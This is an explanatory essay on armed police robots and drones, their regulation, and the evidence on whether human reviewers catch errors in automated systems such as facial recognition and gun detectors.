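No school had used the drones in a real shooting when Blad wrote. The public has seen them crash into mannequins in controlled conditions, but a real attacker could run, hide or shoot back. EFF asks what would happen if an attacker fired at a small moving drone while people were fleeing behind it. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, says the approach rests on unrealistic assumptions about shootings. He would first ask a school whether it had taken other steps that are far more likely to prevent deaths.

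Operators could also misidentify people. EFF warns that the drones could hurt bystanders or people trying to help. Florida allows some trained school staff to carry guns, so an operator in another state might have a few seconds to decide whether an armed adult in a corridor is the attacker or a staff member looking for the attacker. Exercises could measure how often operators get this wrong, provided they include moving people, smoke, noise and armed helpers, and the operators don't know in advance who the attacker is.

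The company wants its drones in every American school, partly as a deterrent. If they work, police may ask to use them against an armed man in a shopping centre, and then against an unarmed man who refuses to come out of a house. EFF objects to the school drones partly because they would make armed drones seem a normal way to handle other policing problems. That risk is a reason to limit where police may use the drones, but a weak reason to keep them out of schools if tests show that they would save children.

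### Rules for armed police robots

A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. The law does not apply to ground robots like the one in Dallas. Otherwise, whether police can use armed robots and drones depends largely on local policy and on what manufacturers will sell.

Police policies and suppliers' promises can both change quickly. In June 2026 New Orleans police published a draft drone manual that allowed weapons with the written approval of the superintendent, the head of the force. *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* (Gault, 2026) reports that the version that took effect on 1 July bans weapons on drones altogether. The police say the earlier text was only a draft and that they will not arm drones. One of their suppliers, Skydio, promised in 2020 not to put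 weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it was not the company's place to tell the military what it could do with them. EFF fears that the same attitude will extend to police.

State legislators have tried to set firmer limits. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill against robots equipped with weapons that made no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because, Police Magazine (2024) reports, police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to deliver less-lethal force, for example to drive an armed suspect out of a building. Newsom's example is reasonable, since the alternative may be to send in officers with guns. But it supports an exception for armed people behind barricades, while his veto left police free to use robots against anyone.

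The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), bill H.5444, would make it a crime to own or operate a robot with a weapon, and it counts chemical irritants and projectiles as weapons. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to test and train for permitted uses. The Daily Hampshire Gazette summarises these exceptions as "bomb disposal or imminent threats", which could be taken to include shooting a dangerous person, but the bill permits only the destruction of property in response to an imminent threat. Police could use a robot to blow open a door to reach a gunman, but they could not use one to kill him, as Dallas police did.

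The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person. Police would have to publicly report every use of an armed robot, including its target and purpose, and would need a warrant to send one anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter. The House passed the bill in May 2026 by 155 votes to 1. It had not become law as of July, and Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* noted that the legislature's formal session would end on the 31st.

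By contrast, a bill in Congress, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act, would have the FAA run a trial of police drones with non-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, for active shootings, hostage-takings and other situations that put lives at serious risk. The FAA would also have to create a faster approval process for SWAT teams, the police units that handle such emergencies, according to the office of Senator Jim Justice, the bill's sponsor. The legislation tracker BillSponsor lists no action on the bill after its introduction on 15 April 2026. Troy Nehls, one of its backers in the House of Representatives, proposed a similar trial in 2023, DRONELIFE reports.

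The bill's supporters say drones would protect officers, hostages and even suspects. A trial is a sensible way to test this claim, provided it records how officers would otherwise have handled each case. Without that record, police could count every use of a Taser drone as a life saved.

The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all robotic force against people, including threats and less-lethal weapons, because police are too well shielded from oversight and liability and too little is known about how armed robots affect people. It suggests the moratorium could last until a task force has studied the machines, set standards for them and consulted the communities most likely to face them. EFF wants a lasting ban on robots and drones that cause any bodily harm, and wants cities not to buy armed ones.

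| Rule or proposal | Status | Killing by robot | Less-lethal force by robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy | Adopted 2022 | Banned | Not banned |
| New Orleans drone manual | Took effect July 2026 | Weapons banned on drones | Weapons banned on drones |
| California bill | Vetoed 2024 | Would have banned armed robots | Would have banned armed robots |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed by the House, May 2026 | Would ban | Would ban |
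| Federal drone bill | Introduced April 2026 | Outside the trial | Would test on drones |
| Policing Project | Proposal | Would ban pending study | Would ban pending study |
| EFF | Proposal | Would ban | Would ban |

The wording of such rules determines which machines and users they cover. A 2026 proposal in New York City would stop police from arming robots or using them in ways likely to injure people, but its sponsor says it will not apply to drones. EFF insists that rules cover both robots and drones, which would close this gap. In New York State, one proposal would ban armed robots for civilians but exempt police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Another, which was in committee in January 2026, would forbid police to use armed robots or to use robots for surveillance, according to LegiList's *S 3049*.

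The case for banning lethal robots is stronger than the case for banning less-lethal ones. American police have killed with a robot once in ten years, so a ban would rarely take away an option they would have used. A ban could still lead to deaths in an emergency, but a legislature could make an exception for an attacker who is about to kill someone and whom officers cannot otherwise stop. Police already use less-lethal robots against people behind barricades, and a complete ban might lead to more shootings in those standoffs. But police are also most likely to overuse less-lethal robots. The public reports in the Massachusetts bill would work well for less-lethal robots if legislators allowed their use against armed people behind barricades and required police to describe what they had tried first.

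### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

None of these proposals depends on whether a machine chooses its own targets. Governments have discussed that question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a final report in September 2026. A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with the group's work.

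The conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately, which 163 states had urged the month before.

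These talks mostly don't cover policing. The convention applies to armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence, which police handle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise described the experts' draft as a way to protect people affected by armed conflict. But the amendment lets governments give a new protocol a different scope, so they could include policing.

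A treaty could still influence police indirectly. If governments outlawed autonomous weapons that target people, manufacturers would have less reason to develop them, and fewer would be available for police to buy. National legislators could also copy the treaty's definitions. But if the treaty covered only armed conflict, police could buy autonomous weapons for domestic use unless human rights law or a national ban prevented it.

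The definition of an autonomous weapon also limits the talks. It leaves out remotely operated drones whose targets a person chooses, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Even if governments agreed on a binding treaty and extended it to police, it would not cover the Dallas robot or the school drones. Guariglia's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) therefore addresses American lawmakers rather than the Geneva talks. Many of these lawmakers are only now realising how few protections residents have against armed police machines.

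## Does a person who must approve a machine's output exercise real judgement?

A human in the loop may only approve or reject what a machine proposes, which is much less than the Dallas police decided when they killed a gunman with a robot. Laws and police policies often treat the person's approval as the safeguard, so its value depends on how often the person notices that the machine is wrong.

Suppose an officer had to approve every shot proposed by the machine that flagged 99 attackers and 99 harmless people holding knives. If officers rejected nine in ten of the false alarms, about ten harmless people would die instead of 99, but about 94 would die if officers approved 95% of everything the machine proposed. In both cases the police could truthfully say that a human had approved every killing.

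### What European law asks of a reviewer

The most detailed legal duties are in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many that police use. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

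A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, but police are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The check may also be less strict than it sounds, because an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

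European police do not yet have to meet these requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes those used in law enforcement. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that starts using a face-matching system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

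Other limits are already in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Act's list of prohibited practices has applied since February 2025. According to the text from Mishcon de Reya, that list restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places to purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing an imminent threat to life. The EU's 2016 directive on police data also forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

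The word "solely" leaves a large gap. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's general data protection law has the same limit, and that most AI systems probably escape its rule on automated decisions because a person is involved somewhere. If an officer confirms a match after a two-second glance, police can argue that the decision was not solely automated. A court could examine what the officer contributed, but only if someone brought a case.

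*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether people press a system's stop button when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

### Changing a decision to kill

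In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how people respond when a machine disagrees with them about a target. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone war, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each. Half carried an enemy symbol and half a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant kept or changed their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

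The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it was fallible. The participants did not know that its advice was random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
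| Reversed their decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed with them, but most people switched to its answer when it disagreed. In those disagreements, the online group ended up less accurate than a coin toss. This can happen because there were only two possible answers. If a person is right 65% of the time, the robot is wrong in about 65% of their disagreements, so someone who always switched would be right in only about 35% of them.

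The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants changed their minds in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, compared with 68% for a humanoid that spoke and gestured. They kept some judgement of their own, since they held out more often when they felt confident and when their first answer was correct. But most gave way even though the robot warned that it could be wrong, which casts doubt on a law that relies on reviewers being aware of automation bias.

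Deferring to the robot was understandable from the participants' point of view. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, they could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. But they trusted a machine without evidence of its accuracy, a mistake that an officer using a new threat detector could easily make too.

The participants were students and online volunteers, not police, and the task was not especially stressful. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military targeting, and call for tests on soldiers and police. An officer watching live video can look again at a man's hands, so the experiment is most relevant when the evidence disappears quickly or the officer has to rely on the machine for something off screen.

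People may be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often said that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot reported following it blindly. Self-reports are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the two results are compatible. An officer might reject a machine's advice to shoot a man, yet accept its mistaken report that he is holding a gun, which can be enough to get him killed.

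### Reviewing a machine that is usually right

The robot's advice in that experiment was worthless by design, but police would presumably buy a machine that was usually right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a police reviewer would.

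The differences here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

One set of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks:

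| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents did most of the reviewing and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. More capable models have therefore not removed the problem. But the results vary widely between tasks,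 so the averages cannot predict how well officers would work with a particular machine.

With the hotel reviews, the AI beat people at spotting fakes by 18 percentage points, and people working with the AI kept 14 points of that lead. In the imagined city, officers wrongly kill ten people a year and a machine would wrongly kill six. If officers who had to approve the machine's shots kept the same share of its advantage, about seven people would be wrongly killed each year. That is about one more death a year than if the machine decided alone, whereas leaving the whole decision to officers would mean four more.

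Under that compromise, if the machine really is better and the officers cannot tell when it is wrong, they save the most lives by approving whatever it proposes. They would then approve every decision while exercising almost no judgement, and people who want an officer to decide because they care about dignity or moral reasons would have gained very little.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions offer evidence from professionals doing their real jobs. In some American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial and recommends a decision, which the judge may overrule. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges improved on the algorithm when they overruled it. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so they developed statistical methods to deal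 with the missing outcomes.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some people can therefore review a machine well, and an employer that measures results can find out who they are.

The NBER paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* uses data beginning in 2016 to study bail judges, who predict events that may be weeks away. A police officer at the scene may see or hear something the software missed, so the study is weak evidence about how officers would perform in an armed encounter. It does show that professionals with legal training can overrule a machine badly even when they are in no physical danger.

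Judges also have reasons to agree with an algorithm that have nothing to do with its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright says this fits the idea that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can share the blame with the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

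Police reviewers could face similar pressure. An officer who dismisses a machine's warning has to explain that choice if the suspect then kills a colleague, whereas one who approves a mistaken shot can point to the warning. Unless police managers examine wrongful approvals as closely as wrongful refusals, approving will often be safer for the officer's career.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

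Facial recognition provides the best field evidence on how police review a machine's output, because officers have used it for years and some of their mistakes have become public. The software compares a face from a photograph or video with those in a database and returns the people who look most similar. An officer must then find out whether one of them committed the crime.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom American police have wrongly arrested since 2019 after bad software matches, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Software flagged one of them, Jalil Richardson, as an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors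 dropped the charges.

Investigators in that case made one further check, by showing a set of photographs to the buyer of the car and his brother. The ACLU explained in another Jacksonville case why this kind of check is flawed as independent evidence. When the software picks an innocent person, it does so because they look like the criminal, and police then choose the other photographs to resemble that innocent person. The witness may easily pick the software's choice, since that face is likely to look the most like the person they saw.

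Comparing more photographs has the same weakness. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that a detective in Fargo, North Dakota, appears to have checked a match for a bank fraudster only against Angela Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures. Lipps had never been to North Dakota. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but nobody looked at them until her lawyer asked for them, months after her arrest.

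Even an accurate match can lead to the wrong person. In another Jacksonville case, someone trying to arrange sex with a child posed as a supermarket manager and sent the manager's photographs to an undercover officer. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that facial recognition led police to the manager, who had sent nothing. A judge approved the arrest warrant and prosecutors took the case forward, but they all relied on the same thin police investigation.

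Automation bias is clearest in a case from Reno, Nevada. In 2023 a casino's software reported a "100 percent" match between a customer, Jason Killinger, and a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger showed officer Richard Jager a driving licence with his photograph and a different name. This was good evidence that the software was wrong, but Jager explained it away. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the licensing office, and arrested him.

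These cases do not show how often officers fail, because nobody has published a comparable count of bad matches that American officers caught. The wrongful arrests that reach the news may be a small share of all matches, or there may be other victims who never learned that software was involved.

Live facial recognition cameras scan passers-by and alert officers to people on a watch list. The Home Office linked the technology to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. That total shows that police find the technology useful, but not how well officers judge its alerts, because it doesn't include the number of false alarms or how often officers decided against stopping someone.

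In a 2026 trial, police cameras in Western Australia scanned over 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police give this as an error rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was nearly 4%. An officer who sees about 25 correct alerts for every false one may well stop expecting mistakes.

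American courts have begun to require more than a face recognition match to justify an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud at a bank he had not visited. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, but the lawsuit alleges that he failed to verify Osorio's identity properly.

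### When checking means redoing the work

Some of these errors were easy to catch. A detective can ask an employer whether a suspect was at work without understanding face-matching software. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that review can work for narrow tools like this because the reviewer contributes something the software does not. The software gives a score with a known error rate, and the officer considers whether it makes sense given everything else about the case.

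They think that this arrangement breaks down for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, when police use them to summarise intelligence or assess risks. Their argument runs:

1. The model produces the kind of analysis that an officer would otherwise have written.
2. To find a mistake in it, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out.
3. A reviewer who already knows it does not need the model, and one who works it out has done the job again.
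4. Police can therefore save time or check the work properly, but not both.

Reading the model's explanation does not solve this. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a model can give convincing reasons that did not produce its answer.

The second premise is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a model searches ten hours of video for a red van and returns ten clips of 30 seconds each. An officer can check them in five minutes. If doing a task takes time t, checking the result takes time k, and a share q of results need redoing, then review saves time whenever

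k + qt < t.

If a report takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check, and one in five needs a complete rewrite, the average time is 27 minutes per report.

But the officer who checks the ten clips does not see what the model missed. If another part of the video shows that the suspect was somewhere else, only someone who watches all ten hours will find it. A summary of witness statements can link every sentence to its source and still leave out the statement that clears the suspect. Police could redo a random sample of the work to measure how often this happens. That would help them decide whether to keep using the model, but it would not protect a suspect whose case was not in the sample.

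Relins and Birks are therefore right about judgements and completeness, but not about facts that an officer can quickly look up. They recommend pausing the use of general-purpose models in operational policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. Their argument supports a pause much more strongly for risk assessments than for finding a van.

Some parts of a decision to shoot are easier to check than others. Suppose a machine recommends shooting a man outside some shops because he is holding a knife and is about to attack. An officer looking at him can confirm the knife almost immediately. To confirm that he is about to attack, the officer has to judge his intentions, which repeats the work the machine has just done. If the officer does this properly, the machine has saved little time, but an officer who approves the recommendation without doing it has in effect let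 the machine decide whether the man lives.

### Who takes the blame

A weak reviewer may be worse than none. In a 2022 article quoted by Wilson and colleagues, the policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job. He adds that they help governments adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Without a reviewer, a police force has to defend the machine's own record, but with one it can buy a worse machine and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

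Defenders of human review can answer that, without these rules, some police forces would buy the same machine and have nobody check it. Reviewers can also add a lot when they are better at the task than the machine, as they were with the birds. Green's argument is therefore more a reason to make police prove that their reviewers catch errors than to get rid of reviewers.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer who takes the blame without having had real control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the machine and the organisations that built and bought it.

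The Reno arrest fits this description in part. In January 2026 Jager testified that he took full responsibility for an arrest that should never have happened. But Biometric Update reports that his sergeant had told him to make it and that the department had no policy on facial recognition. The lawsuit also alleges that the city failed to train its officers. Jager still had some control, because he was holding Killinger's licence and could have let him go. It is fair to blame him for ignoring the licence, but his accepting the blame should not excuse the city.

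In a clearer case, an officer would have three seconds to approve a robot's shot at a man whose hands are out of view. If the officer approves it and the man turns out to be harmless, his death would still be recorded as approved by a human. The officer could have refused but did not have enough time or information to know when to refuse, so this would not meet the usual definition of meaningful human control.

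In the Kentucky case, the judge also ruled that the detective did not have qualified immunity at this stage, so Osorio can pursue a claim against him personally. That could improve reviews of face matches. If approving a match is currently the safe choice for an officer's career, the prospect of a lawsuit makes it less safe, and a detective in a fraud case has time to check the match with a few phone calls. The officer with three seconds to decide has no time to check, so the same threat would mostly determine who pays damages afterwards.

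### Designs that improve review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four things an effective reviewer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. A tired or bored officer may fall short even when able to see the problem and stop the machine.

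In workshops, small groups of people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. Police could similarly send doubtful matches to their best reviewers, but this would miss false matches with high confidence scores, like the "100 percent" match in Reno.

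Another idea is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced people's trust in bad advice. In their own study, participants answered first and most still gave way, so asking for an answer first is not enough. A stronger rule for lethal force would forbid firing whenever the person and the machine disagree. Even with the random robot, this would have roughly halved strikes on civilians, but also strikes on enemies. With a more accurate machine, the rule would block fewer justified shots.

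The EU's two-person check can also work well if the two people are independent. If each would accept a false match 30% of the time, two people judging separately would both accept it only 9% of the time. If the second person knows what the first decided and agrees, the figure stays at 30%. To get the full benefit, police would have to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, and preferably hide the software's score from both.

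Police can also require evidence that does not come from the machine. Eurasia Review proposes asking what would still connect a suspect to the crime without the software's suggestion. Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement that its police need independent evidence before they seek a warrant, and Western Australia does not allow an arrest on a live alert alone. Applied strictly, such a rule would probably have prevented the arrests of Richardson and Lipps. It would have helped the supermarket manager less, unless police also had to show that he had sent the messages.

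The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from an AI made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that explained its output. This comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Relins and Birks warn about convincing but false reasons, so police should test whether explanations help officers reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones.

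Training and working conditions may help too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They recommend deliberate pauses, training to recognise fatigue, regular rotation of reviewers, and practice to maintain reviewers' skills. These proposals draw on decades of research into automation, but the paper does not report a trial of them.

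A police force could test its reviewers by planting false alarms in their ordinary work, where no arrest or shot could follow. It would learn what share of them each officer rejects and could give the job to the officers who do best, much as a court could learn from the one in ten judges who beat the bail algorithm. For armed encounters, the test would have to use simulations and allow only as much time as a real attack would, because an officer who catches nearly every false alarm in two minutes may catch very few in two seconds.

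## Can the lethal decision be kept apart from the automated decisions before it?

The usual compromise lets machines handle the early steps of police work, such as spotting a threat and sending officers, and leaves any decision to kill to the officer who arrives. This works only if early mistakes don't distort that decision. Either someone must catch a false alarm before officers act on it, or the officers must recognise it when they arrive. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at four teenagers even though reviewers had caught a machine's mistake within two minutes.

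### A bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how the company's staff review the stronger alerts and forward some to school officials, who decide whether to involve the police.

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. According to a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, the software gave a 90% probability that he was holding a gun, and the company's reviewers passed the alert on.

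Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

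The principal did not notice that the alert had been cancelled until after police had cleared the school grounds, according to the Baltimore Banner's account of findings by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message.

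According to the lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, at least six police cars came and many of the officers had drawn their guns. The officers made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched their clothes and belongings. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit also alleges the officers had a picture of Allen with the bag but did not study it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these allegations.

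Omnilert and the schools superintendent both said that the system had worked as intended, because it had flagged a possible gun for people to check. That is true, and the county's reviewers also did their job, but cancelling the alert in Omnilert did not stop a telephone call to the precinct. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could pass it on.

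The warning may also have become more certain as people passed it on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand account, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, which does not consider race. This is weak evidence, because a detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes about people with dark skin. Comparing error rates across groups would be a better test. The grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which error rates would not show.

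### Why most gun alerts are false

False alarms from Omnilert were routine. The inspector general found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's initial flags needed the police. Matthews cautions that the rest were not all mistakes about guns, since some involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look.

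Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if guns are rare enough. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real product. Suppose cameras screen a million people a day and one of them has a gun. The system detects 95% of guns and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 screenings. On an average day it produces 0.95 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so the share of alerts that are true is

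0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%.

A human reviewer can improve on this, but how much depends on how many false alarms they cancel. The table shows the results over 100 days, during which 100 people have guns. Both reviewers forward 98% of the true alerts.

| Illustrative case | True alerts | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Reviewer cancels half of the false alarms | 93 | 500 | 16% |
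| Reviewer cancels 95% of the false alarms | 93 | 50 | 65% |

The better reviewer still sends police to a harmless person every other day. If even one in 20 of the false alarms this reviewer cancels reaches the police anyway, as one did at Kenwood, officers will respond to about 98 false alarms instead of 50, and fewer than half of their responses will involve a gun.

An officer could not work any of this out from the software's confidence score. An officer might take the 90% in Allen's case to mean that nine in ten such alerts involve a gun. The county's record gives no reason to think alerts were anywhere near that reliable, although other alerts may have had lower scores, and needing the police is not quite the same as involving a gun.

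Omnilert could reduce false alarms by having its software ignore less certain cases, but it would then miss more guns. The company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It already faces a lawsuit in which a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that the software failed to spot the gunman's pistol.

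### From the alert to the trigger

An officer who has heard about a gun interprets what happens next differently. Suppose a young man reaches into his pocket, and people with guns are four times as likely to do this as people without them. Bayes' rule says that the officer should multiply the odds of a gun by four:

- If the officer knows that 9% of alerts are true, the chance of a gun rises to about 28%.
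- If the officer believes that 90% are true, it rises to about 97%.

Both officers see the same movement. A gun in a pocket is not yet an attack, so neither figure would justify shooting by itself. But the second officer is already almost sure there is a gun and may need to see very little more before firing. A person still makes the final decision, but that decision can depend on how much the person trusts the software.

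The alert can also leave officers less time to find out that it is wrong. Officers who expect a gun may arrive quickly, in numbers and with their own guns drawn, and the person in front of them then has a second or two to react safely. Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket by the time police pulled up (Griffin, 2025), and he raised his hands. If he had reached for the bag to show it to them, he would have moved much as Amadou Diallo did before New York officers shot him. The students' lawyer says that one officer thanked them for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

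In January 2024, Chicago police officers responded to a gunshot sensor alert on a street where a boy was playing with fireworks. An officer heard a bang and fired at the boy, but missed. Chicago's police oversight agency found that nobody had fired a gun at the officers. The alert had given them a reason to expect gunfire, though they might have mistaken a firework for a gunshot without it.

A false alert can make a killing more likely and also help the officer defend it in court. Under the *Graham* test, a report of a gun is one of the facts that can make an officer's use of force reasonable. Baltimore County police defended the Kenwood officers by saying they had acted appropriately on the information they had. If one of them had shot Allen, the officer's lawyers could have made the same argument.

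Courts can refuse to let police rely on an unchecked automated match. In 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen plate from a truck. The car's crew radioed the match without confirming it. A sergeant stopped behind Green at a red light but did not compare her plate with the number given over the radio. Officers then pointed guns at her and made her kneel in handcuffs. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court allowed her lawsuit to continue and said that an unconfirmed match does not by itself justify a stop.

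The sergeant's defence was that he had assumed the camera car's crew had checked the plate. The reading reached him over the radio as another officer's report, and he trusted a colleague to have checked it, which is a different failing from automation bias. The Kenwood officers also got their information from a colleague, who had it from a principal.

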